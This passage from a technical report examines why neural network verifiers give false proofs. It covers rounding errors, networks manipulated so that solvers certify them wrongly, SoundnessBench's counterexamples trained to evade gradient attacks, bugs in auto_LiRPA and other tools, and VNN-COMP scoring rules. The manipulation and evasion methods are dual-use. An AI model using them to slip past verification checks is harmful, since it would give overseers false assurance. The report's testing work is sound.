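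The switches rely on very large weights, which the researchers admit are "quite obvious to detect". They suggest spreading these weights over several layers, as Zombori and colleagues did, but they did not test this.

### Networks that nobody has manipulated

The problem appears to be much smaller for ordinary networks. Murray found no false certificates for unmodified classifiers at the distances people use. He explains that a certificate fails only if the rounding errors exceed the slack in the proof, and that most certified images have plenty of slack.

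In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) measured how close an input has to be to a decision boundary for the order of additions to change its label. They placed points exactly on the boundary of a simple linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, then moved them away in steps of 10⁻¹². At least one of the orders they simulated could flip the label up to a distance of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, and none could beyond that distance.

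Repeated testing underestimated this range. In 1,000 identical runs on a graphics card, the flips stopped at about 0.7 × 10⁻⁹, and some labels may flip only once in a thousand runs. Other jobs on the same card also affect the order. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a background calculation of a carefully chosen size, which pushed borderline points toward the label they wanted at least 82.7% of the time. They also found that standard measurements could overstate robustness by up to 4.6% in tests that included graph neural networks, which classify items in a network of links.

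Small numerical differences affect language models more, because these models feed each word they generate back in as input. A difference in the last digit can change one word, and then the rest of the answer. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated runs of hosted models gave task scores up to 70% apart, even with settings that should have made the models deterministic. Nobody has a formal proof about these models that such differences could invalidate, but an evaluation score from a single run can be unreliable for the same reason.

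### Verifying the code instead

A C program specifies the number format and the order of operations, so a proof about the program applies to what runs, as long as the compiler preserves that order. Edoardo Manino and colleagues tested how well this approach works in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the study of eight general-purpose program verifiers described earlier.

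One example is SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic would prove that the function never decreases, which is false for the code.

Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 450 tasks in which the property holds and 462 in which it fails. The tasks range from single mathematical functions to complete networks. For functions of one variable, the researchers found the right answers by trying every possible 32-bit input. They designed other tasks around a known answer, for example by converting a logical formula into a network. The answers are least reliable for 125 true properties from the neural network verification competition, where the researchers had to trust verifiers that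 assume real arithmetic.

The competition's false properties could be checked by running the reported counterexamples through the C code. For 2 of 208 properties, none of the counterexamples worked. Nobody had built these networks to deceive a verifier, so small differences between the model and the code can occasionally change a verdict without manipulation.

The eight tools were 2LS, CBMC, CPAChecker, DIVINE, ESBMC, PeSCo, Pinaka and UAutomizer. Each had 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3% and none on 86%. The 3% understates how often their verdicts were wrong, because it is a share of all tasks, including those they failed to decide. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 were wrong, or 22%. About a quarter of CBMC's definite verdicts were false alarms (121 of 492), and Pinaka was wrong in 82 of 197. Apart from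 PeSCo's 10 false proofs, all the errors were false alarms.

Many of CBMC's false alarms came from mathematical functions such as tanh. CBMC did not have the code for these functions, so it allowed them to return almost any plausible value and found counterexamples that could never occur. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code from a standard library, CBMC's false alarms fell to 25, while its correct verdicts fell only from 371 to 354. But the same change raised PeSCo's false proofs from 10 to 27.

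The other obstacle is network size. The average tool correctly solved 42% of tasks with a single layer but only 3% of tasks with networks trained by reinforcement learning, which have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons.

The benchmark has also helped developers find errors. The 2023 version of ESBMC gives 210 false proofs and 85 false alarms on these tasks. Its developers traced the rise in wrong answers to a faulty implementation of one proof method, which they discovered only after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench. The 2024 version gives no wrong answers, but the 2025 version gives 10 false proofs. The 2026 version again gives no wrong answers, but it solves only 114 tasks, half as many as the year before.

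### Fixing the environment

Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the environment always performs the same operations in the same order, bound propagation can follow that order and be practically sound. A small network running on a single processor thread often meets this condition. On graphics cards, the developer has to enforce it, and most measurements of the overhead come from language models.

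The usual method forces the card to add in the same order whatever the batch size. Zhao and colleagues found that this increased the time for one step of text generation, with 32 requests in the batch, from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Across their tests, the number of requests a server could handle fell by up to 74%. Their system, CoRun, pads every batch to the same size during generation, which keeps the order the same. This reduced the time to 32.6 milliseconds, about two-thirds longer than with no guarantee.

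Guaranteeing deterministic results can also slow the service for users who do not need them. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that handled 11 requests at once and produced 56% less output when one of them required deterministic results.

Repeatable results require more than a fixed order of additions. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the serving software must also supply the same inputs each time, including any stored results from earlier in the text. According to *EigenAI* (2026), different generations of graphics cards, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, round slightly differently, so deterministic results require a single type of card. CoRun's guarantee likewise covers only one combination of hardware, software and number format. A proof that relies on such a guarantee may need to be repeated after an upgrade.

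### Allowing for every order

The alternative to fixing the order of additions is to calculate an error bound that holds for every order. Murray's certifier uses a standard bound for a sum of n products. The rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the sum of 1, 1 and 2²⁴, the bound is about 3, so the permitted range around the true value of 2²⁴ + 2 includes the 2²⁴ that interval arithmetic missed.

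Using the bound lowered the share of inputs Murray could certify by between 1.2 and 6.1 percentage points on the four classifiers he tested besides the MNIST and CIFAR10 networks discussed earlier. The bound assumes that each operation rounds according to the usual standard, so it does not yet cover chips that merge several operations or use their own low-precision arithmetic. Murray's computer-checked proof covers only additions performed in sequence, and the extension to other orders relies on a textbook result.

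### Whole-number arithmetic

Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the number format. Developers can use this by quantizing a network, which means converting its weights and intermediate values to whole numbers, usually of 8 bits. Fixed-point arithmetic, a closely related method, stores every value as a whole-number multiple of a fixed step. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible route to practically sound verification, because its rounding error has a known limit.

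Quantization produces a different network, so a proof about the original does not carry over, and the developer has to check that the new network is still accurate. Cordeiro and colleagues note that leading tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN use real numbers, while verifying a quantized network requires a different representation. Researchers instead use integer programming or solvers that reason about individual bits. Quantization can also add many more cases. A ReLU has only two, but rounding its output to 8 bits can produce up to 256 values, and a bit-exact proof has to account for all of them. Some binarized networks, whose values have only two levels, are easier to verify because the whole question can be expressed as a problem in pure logic. But such coarse values make it harder to preserve the original network's accuracy.

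## What programming mistakes have been found in neural network verifiers, and how were they found?

Rounding error can cause a verifier to give wrong results even when its code does what its programmers intended. Verifiers also contain ordinary programming mistakes, which can produce false proofs without an attacker.

Finding these mistakes is difficult because nobody knows the right answer for the hardest instances. If a verifier reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the property may be true, or the verifier may be wrong. Developers usually compare their tool's answers with those of other tools, but this doesn't help when only one tool can solve the instance.

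### A perfect result that was wrong

This happened at the 2023 neural network verification competition, where the α,β-CROWN team had contributed a set of problems about vision transformers. These image classifiers cut a picture into patches and relate them using the attention mechanism found in language models. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team chose the problems by discarding images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple verifier could handle, then keeping 100 images for each of two networks.

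No participant found a counterexample to any of these problems, and Marabou reported a proof for every one. Zhou and colleagues write that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

The filtering had removed most of the instances that could have exposed the error. A program that answered UNSAT to everything would have had the same perfect result. The competition still used this set in 2026, with a warning that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. In a separate set of image classifiers, the same team deliberately kept some instances with known counterexamples, which made up about 18% of the total.

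### Hiding a counterexample

A known counterexample tests a verifier's proof code only if the quick attack that the verifier runs first fails to find it. That attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the allowed region and repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, without leaving the region. For SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to have counterexamples that this attack misses.

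Each network has 20 random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, each randomly labeled 0 or 1. For ten of them, the researchers choose a secret nearby point that the network has to mislabel. They create this point by shifting every coordinate of the input by 98% to 100% of the allowed ε, which puts it close to a corner of the region. The other ten have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

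Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what the researchers want. Here the loss has two parts. One part is the average, over the planted points, of

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

where s_right and s_wrong are the scores of the right and wrong labels. This becomes zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. A standard loss would keep increasing the lead, which makes the counterexample easier to find. In a comparison on four network designs, at most 1.2 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden on average without the 0.01 cap, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it.

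The other part is adversarial training, in which each round uses PGD to search for mistakes around all 20 inputs and trains the network to correct them. This conflicts with the planted mistakes, and correcting the newest error tends to bring back older ones. The researchers therefore train on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. When they used only the latest round, no counterexample stayed hidden.

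After training, they attacked each network much harder, using PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps as well as a collection of attacks called AutoAttack, and discarded every instance whose counterexample these attacks found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks, plus the 260 instances with nothing planted. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from the nearest correctly labeled input. These distances are much larger than ordinary rounding error, so a false proof here probably indicates a bug.

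### False proofs by tool

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, allowing 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits the problem on neurons and one that splits it on ranges of the input. They also included versions of Marabou from two different years. The totals below combine their results for individual networks.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
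|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 of 206 | Vision transformers (19), tanh (10) |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 of 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None |

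Some of the percentages behind these totals rest on very few instances. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for 100% of the hidden counterexamples in one pooling network, but that network had only one. The evidence from another pooling network is stronger, because both tools gave false proofs for all nine of its hidden counterexamples when splitting on neurons.

The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because a verifier that proves nothing about a type of network cannot give a false proof about it, whatever bugs it contains. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 do not support the vision transformers, which is why their totals are out of 186. They also could not prove any of the pooling and tanh instances without planted counterexamples.

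The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 19 of the 20 hidden counterexamples in the vision transformers, a type of network also used in that year's competition. The cause is still unknown, but Marabou's developers suspect its connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver.

Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error had to be before the benchmark revealed it. One bug shrank the input region and the bounds inside the network, and another discarded a random share of new branches. On the four networks they used, the first false proof appeared only when the first bug shrank the bounds by 26% to 50%, or when the second discarded 38% to 45% of the branches.

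Those errors are large, given that shrinking the region by just over 2% already excludes the planted points. But the verifier still has to finish a proof for the rest of the region before time runs out, which is probably why the smaller errors went undetected. SoundnessBench could therefore miss a subtle bug in a verifier that is too slow to finish the false proof.

### The pooling bug

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a wrong assumption about average pooling in auto_LiRPA. Both tools compute bounds with this library, which the α,β-CROWN team developed.

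The verifier auto_LiRPA had a bug in how it handled average-pooling layers, which slide a window across an image and replace the numbers inside it with their average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. The code was written as if the two were always equal, with the windows side by side. When they differed, auto_LiRPA returned unsound results without a warning.

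Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 and the window is three pixels wide. With a stride of 3, the windows contain 0, 0, 3 and 3, 0, 0, so both averages are 1. With a stride of 2, the second window starts one pixel earlier and contains 3, 3, 0, so its average is 2. A verifier that assumes a stride of 3 would calculate 1 where the network calculates 2, so even if its later steps were all correct, they would apply to a different network.

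Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug. Both verifiers have adopted the fix.

The version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition could not have exposed this bug. According to Ladner and colleagues, it has two networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs, which most verifiers support. It leaves out average pooling, tanh and transformers, the only features on which verifiers produced false proofs in the original benchmark.

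### Networks that are robust by construction

SoundnessBench has known answers only for false properties. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks for which the property is known to be true. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, constructs these networks in nine ways. They used it to produce 225 instances and ran five verifiers on them.

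One of these methods is called "constant on a box". In one dimension, it uses the function

g(x) = t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

where the allowed inputs all lie between a and b. Suppose a = 0.4, b = 0.6 and t = 2. At x = 0.45, the ReLUs receive −0.05 and −0.15, so both return 0 and g(x) = 2. The same happens for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. Outside that range the output changes, and at x = 0.7 it is 2.1.

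The designer applies a function like this to every input coordinate and feeds the results into a second network. Every allowed input reaches the second network as the same list of numbers, so its output is always the same. Running it once shows which label scores highest, however large the network is. Four of the verifiers proved all five instances of this type, whose second networks had up to 50 layers. The fifth verifier, nnenum, did not support them.

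Another method uses pairs of neurons to produce harder problems. One neuron in each pair receives γ + d and the other receives γ − d, where γ is a positive constant and d depends on the input. The two values always add up to 2γ, so at least one neuron is active. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately allows both to output zero, so it has to split the problem into many cases. PyRAT proved all 14 instances of this type, while α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

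| Verifier | Correct proofs | False alarms | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false alarms to numerical tolerances, the small violations that solvers accept when checking a constraint. They triggered some of these alarms by calculating r*, the smallest change that flips a network's label, and then asking whether the network was robust to changes of up to 0.999 r*, which it is by a small margin.

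The answers are less certain for 53 of the 225 instances, which fall into two groups. In one group, the value of r* comes from a numerical solver, which has its own tolerances. In the other, the networks compute polynomials, and the researchers searched numerically for places where the label changes and kept the instances where they found none. For the other instances, the answer follows from a mathematical argument.

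### A bug in handling "or"

Testing a verifier only on true properties cannot reveal false proofs, because a program that always answered UNSAT would get all 225 right. Troxell and colleagues therefore also generated instances with a limit slightly above r*, where a counterexample must exist. One popular open-source verifier, which they do not name, reported some of these as proved.

The verifier combined several answers incorrectly. Suppose a network is given a picture of a 7. A counterexample exists if some allowed change to the picture makes any of the other nine digits score higher than 7. The verifier should report SAT as soon as it finds one such digit, UNSAT only after it has ruled out all nine, and "unknown" if it finds none but cannot decide about some of them.

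The faulty code was in an optional preliminary step based on mixed-integer programming. It checked the rivals one at a time but returned only the last result. If only one rival could win, the answer would be right only if that rival was checked last. For example, if 1 could beat 7 but 9, checked last, could not, the code would report that the network was robust.

The developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. It may have gone unnoticed because ordinary attacks usually find counterexamples quickly, while a limit just above r* leaves very few to find.

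### Logic formulas with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark contains both true and false properties. Edoardo Manino, who also led the study of neural networks written in C, proposed it for the competition. It has 100 random logic formulas, each with 2 to 100 yes-or-no variables and up to five times as many clauses. Half of the formulas have a solution that satisfies every clause.

Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, in which 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. A clause such as "p or q or not s" can be written as

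ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − s)).

This is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails, which happens only when p = 0, q = 0 and s = 1. But the network also accepts fractions. With p = q = 0.5 and s = 1, the expression is 0 even though neither p nor q is 1. Half of the network therefore checks the clauses, the other half detects fractional inputs, and each half has its own output. A counterexample must satisfy all the clauses using only 0s and 1s, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

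The correct verdict comes from the formula and does not depend on any neural network verifier. The benchmark can reveal false proofs as well as false alarms, but only in code that handles small, fully connected ReLU networks.

### Shrinking a failing case

After a test exposes an error, the developer still has to find it in the code, and the network that triggers it may have thousands of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automated delta debugging, a standard technique that removes parts of a failing case as long as the failure persists.

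DelBugV usually needs a second verifier for comparison. If the two disagree, one must have reported SAT and supplied a counterexample, and running the network on that input shows which is wrong. DelBugV then simplifies the network one step at a time. It can replace each ReLU in a layer with the case that applies at the counterexample, which makes the layer linear, and merge that layer with the next one. It can also merge pairs of neurons. It keeps a change only if the verifiers still disagree or the faulty one still returns an invalid counterexample.

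Elsaleh and Katz applied this to 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum. The networks shrank from between 310 and 9,326 neurons to at most 13, an average reduction of 96.8%. In six cases, only the input and output layers remained. These networks compute only weighted sums, with no ReLUs, so the remaining error cannot come from how the verifier handles ReLUs.

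A simplification could make the faulty verifier answer correctly and the other one fail. The two would still disagree, but the developer would debug the wrong tool. Elsaleh and Katz think this is unlikely because each change is small, and they suggest using several reference verifiers to reduce the risk. DelBugV can work without a second verifier if the original error is an invalid counterexample, but for a false proof it needs another tool that gets the answer right.

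### Checking the bounds directly

Developers can test a verifier's bounds without knowing whether the property is true. They run the network on a random allowed input, record the values in each layer, and compare them with the bounds. A value clearly outside its bounds reveals an error. In the pooling example, the network would produce an average of 2 where the verifier allowed only 1.

Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes a check of this kind. The check compares sampled runs of the network with the verifier's bounds to detect unsoundness. It can catch a bug even when the property is true and there is no counterexample to plant or find.

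However, random inputs rarely produce the most extreme values, and bounds are often wider than necessary, so a bound that is slightly too narrow may still contain every sampled value. The check also does not cover the code that tracks branches or combines verdicts. In the 2026 competition, ACT still had ten results that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample.

Another approach is to check the mathematical rules for calculating bounds before using them. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing these rules and a way to verify that they are sound. To test the method, its developers randomly introduced errors into the rules of existing verifiers, such as replacing a plus with a minus, a maximum with a minimum, or a lower bound with an upper one. The method detected unsoundness in every type of operation tested, usually in less than a second for basic operations. Because the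 errors were artificial, the experiment does not show how many real bugs the method would find. A programmer could also make a mistake when translating a sound rule into a verifier's code.

### What each test can catch

The tests cover different parts of a verifier. For example, SoundnessBench could not have exposed the "or" bug because its networks have only two labels, which leaves only one rival label to check. SAT ReLU could not have exposed it either, because its specification combines two conditions with "and".

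| Fault | Hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | True properties (VeriStress-GT) | Logic formulas (SAT ReLU) | Bound checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bounds for average pooling | Exposed it | No, a proof is always the right answer | No, it has no pooling layers | Probably |
| Only the last "or" result kept | No, there is only one rival label | No, but instances just above r* exposed it | No, the specification has no "or" | No, the bounds can be correct |
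| False alarms from numerical tolerances | No, it has no instances known to be true | Exposed them | Possibly, on formulas without a solution | No, the bounds can be correct |

### Tools that share code

Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed the pooling bug. The two verifiers agreed on all nine false proofs for the same network because both used the same library to calculate bounds. If no third tool had found a counterexample, their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation. DelBugV would not have helped either, because it needs verifiers to disagree.

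Such overlap is common. SuperSimple, a basic verifier that entered the 2026 competition as a baseline, also uses auto_LiRPA. Six of the 13 competing tools can use Gurobi. Marabou's developers suspect that this solver led to Marabou's false proofs, and Zombori and colleagues used large weights to make it produce wrong results. Tools can also share a design without sharing code. For example, n2v is the NNV team's new version of NNV in a different programming language, so a mistake in the method could carry over.

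Until 2026, each team had to write its own code for reading VNN-LIB specifications, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. VNN-LIB 2.0 comes with ready-made parsers for several programming languages. Sharing these parsers should reduce the differences, but a bug in one could make several verifiers check the same wrong property and agree on the answer.

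## How does the verification competition decide which tool is right?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Teams submit their tools, the organizers run them on cloud machines of equal cost, and a script adds up the points. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The competition is itself an evaluation with a harness and a grader, and the grader usually has no correct answer to check the tools' results against.

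The people who run the competition are also insiders. The nine who wrote the 2026 report, Ladner and colleagues, include developers of CORA, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV, n2v, SuperSimple and Vibecheck. Participants propose benchmarks and vote on which ones count toward the main ranking. The α,β-CROWN team, which won that ranking, proposed or helped propose seven of its 24 benchmarks. The organizers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, so anyone can recheck the scores.

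### Points and penalties

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. The organizers raised the penalty after 2022, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). The scoring script then scales each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and it counts a negative total as 0.

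One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen right ones. SV-COMP, the competition for tools that verify ordinary programs, penalizes a wrong proof more than a false alarm, but VNN-COMP does not. A tool that guesses gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times in 16, or about 94% of the time. If some of its wrong answers go unnoticed, it can be right less often and still gain points.

The effect of a mistake on a tool's score also depends on the size of the benchmark. One 2026 benchmark, about safety certificates for control systems, has only 12 instances, so a single mistake outweighs all the points a tool could earn there. The verifier nnenum found three counterexamples on it, made one mistake and scored 0. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers, nnenum made 54 mistakes and still finished with 310 points. Once a tool's total on a benchmark is far below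 zero, further mistakes carry no extra penalty.

### Who has to show evidence

In 2021, the organizers settled disagreements between tools by majority vote and by a rule called "odd one out", which counted a tool as wrong if it disagreed with all the others. Both methods assume that tools make mistakes independently. Given the pooling bug that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared, either method would have marked a third tool wrong for finding the real counterexample.

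The 2022 competition introduced a standard format for counterexamples, which made it possible to check them automatically. Under the current rule, when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation is correct if and only if it supplies a valid counterexample. If it does, every tool that reported a proof for that instance is wrong. This is much better than voting, because one tool with a valid counterexample can overrule all the others.

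However, nobody checks the proofs. An UNSAT verdict earns 10 points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so "verified" in the results means only that no one refuted the verdict. For example, SobolBox, an entry from IIT Gandhinagar, samples the network at many points, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports UNSAT if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026, SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks, with 79 UNSAT verdicts between them. The other leading tools gave the same number of UNSAT verdicts on both, so SobolBox's verdicts were probably right, even though it hadn't proved them.

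The vision transformer benchmark is a harder case. Marabou produced false proofs on it in 2023 and was not penalized. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the fault, which Brix and colleagues mention in a footnote to a report that still ranks Marabou second.

In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of this benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT came tenth overall, and on another set of image classifiers it proved 35 instances while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's 200 proofs may all be correct, but no tool supplied a counterexample that could have tested them. The script scales every score to the best one, so ACT's result also lowered the other teams' scores. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points instead of 100 for its 123 proofs.

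The organizers have not yet judged the tools against known right answers, even where these exist, as in SAT ReLU. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore doing so. Their longer-term goal is to require evidence for UNSAT verdicts too.

### The same counterexample on two machines

The organizers check a counterexample by running the network on it with a standard program, ONNX Runtime. They ignore any output the tool submitted, because some tools gave no output or one that differed from ONNX Runtime's. The rules did not say how to handle such cases. The 2023 report mentions this ambiguity, and the next three reports repeat the passage.

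A new problem arose in 2025 when some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the two rounded differently. The organizers therefore scored the competition twice, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The official ranking accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property, with no tolerance, when the organizers ran it. The alternative ranking also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth.

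This small allowance raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. The number of counterexamples credited to each tool stayed the same, so the increase came from 433 UNSAT verdicts that the looser rule overturned. SobolBox gave 382 of them. NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT gave the other 51, which were not necessarily wrong, since a property can hold by a margin of less than a millionth.

The choice of rule also changed the ranking. NNV came fifth and nnenum sixth under the exact rule, and they swapped places under the looser one. α,β-CROWN's verdicts stayed the same, but its total rose from 1,566.9 to the maximum of 1,600 because its rivals lost points on benchmarks where they had previously set the top score.

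### How a tolerance can change the question

Competitions before 2026 generally allowed a small tolerance, since neither the verifiers nor ONNX Runtime calculate exactly. Ladner and colleagues explain that this is risky because a tolerance enlarges the set of acceptable counterexamples, which can turn a true property into a false one. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right, one about the original property and the other about the relaxed version.

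Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input x may lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output stays below 1.00005. The property holds because the output never exceeds 1. But if the organizers allow every constraint to be missed by 0.0001, then x = 1.00005 counts as a permitted input, and its output violates the property. One tool can then correctly prove the property while another submits a counterexample that the organizers would accept as valid.

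The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly, so x = 1.00005 is no longer acceptable. The organizers then run the network with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python, always on an ordinary processor, and put the result into one of three categories:

| Input within its limits? | Output violates the property? | Points for the tool | Refutes proofs by other tools? |
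|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Yes | Only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ | 10 | No |
| No, or the output misses by more | – | −150 | No |

In the example, a tool could still submit x = 1. The output at that input is 1, which misses the violation by 0.00005, so the submission falls in the middle category. That tool receives full points for a counterexample to a true property, and the tool that proved the property also keeps its points.

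This appears to have happened in 2026, on a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control instances in the extended track, a smaller second ranking. α,β-CROWN answered all 50, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so each must have reported a counterexample for at least one instance that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. None of the three was penalized on this benchmark, which only the middle category in the rules would explain.

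The tolerance keeps correct tools from losing 150 points over a rounding difference, but it also lets some false proofs earn points. If a property is false by a tiny amount, ONNX Runtime may round the output of a genuine counterexample back to the safe side. The tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but so does any tool that falsely proved the property. The rounding attacks on MIPVerify exploited margins of about 10⁻⁷, well within the tolerance.

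Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise. The reference output is itself rounded, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may still change category depending on how the network is run. Fixing the software makes the competition's decision repeatable, but it can't define a valid counterexample for every implementation. The hardware also varies, because the organizers check each counterexample on the type of machine the team chose for its tool, and the teams chose two different types.

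### Correct answers in the wrong format

The competition has also made simpler scoring errors. In 2024, NeuralSAT finished last of eight tools with a score of 0, and CORA came seventh. According to a later note in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), both tools had been penalized for correct results that were not in the expected format. The organizers put the corrected results in an appendix and left the original ranking in the main text.

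On the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT proved 138 properties and received 46 penalties, which gave it 1,380 − 6,900 = −5,520 points and a score of 0. The best tool found 47 counterexamples, so the penalties were probably for correct counterexamples that the script could not read. If those had been counted as correct, NeuralSAT would have had 1,840 of a possible 1,860 points and a score of 98.9. NeuralSAT came second in the whole competition the following year.

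This error made a tool look worse than it was, so its developers had good reason to complain. If a script had misread wrong answers as right ones, no one would have had the same incentive to look for the mistake.

The organizers have since published their evaluation platform, so teams can run the whole process on their own servers before submitting. This should catch many formatting problems early, although one newcomer still had such problems in 2026.

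### Counting incorrect results

Each report since 2024 includes a count of incorrect results for the main ranking. The counts below cover every tool with at least one incorrect result. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2024 | 2025, exact rule | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 281 | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 2 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
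| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | – | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 101 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Marabou | 403 | – | – | – |
| Total | 787 | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

These counts include more than false proofs. The organizers label them "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. A tool gets one entry whether it falsely certifies a dangerous network or finds a real violation but writes the file badly. The first error is more serious for a safety claim because it gives false assurance, while the second is a nuisance.

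Agate's 955 entries seem to be mostly of the second kind. David Shriver, who developed Agate alone, attributes its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission. The bug made the counterexamples invalid, and he has since fixed it. His explanation largely fits the results. Agate was credited with no counterexamples on any benchmark, and on safeNLP it received 661 penalties where the best tools found 662 counterexamples.

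The bug may not explain all of Agate's penalties, though. On a benchmark about power grids, Agate received 15 penalties, but α,β-CROWN had proved all but 7 of the 69 instances. So in at least eight cases, Agate reported a violation of a property that another tool had proved. If those proofs are right, no real counterexamples existed in those cases, so the bug could not have caused the penalties by spoiling one.

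For the other tools, the totals rarely show whether an error was a false proof or an invalid counterexample. Of NeuralSAT's 94 entries, 86 are on safeNLP and 8 are on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. All but four of nnenum's 58 are also on safeNLP. α,β-CROWN's single entry is on SoundnessBench, and CORA's is on SAT ReLU. CORA proved all 50 true properties in SAT ReLU and found counterexamples to 49 of the 50 false ones, so its error must be on the last false property, but it could be of either kind.

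The counts of incorrect results are weak evidence of whether verifiers are improving, because the main ranking grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 24 in 2026, the validation rule changed, and one bug can produce hundreds of entries. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, with 5 incorrect results in one year and 94 in the next. If the listed version is accurate, the difference comes entirely from the instances and the rules. The 2024 note about formatting does not mention Marabou, so Marabou's 403 entries remain unexplained.

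### A verifier written by an AI agent

Five of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had no incorrect results: Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT and Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software people produce by instructing an AI system, often without reading the code closely.

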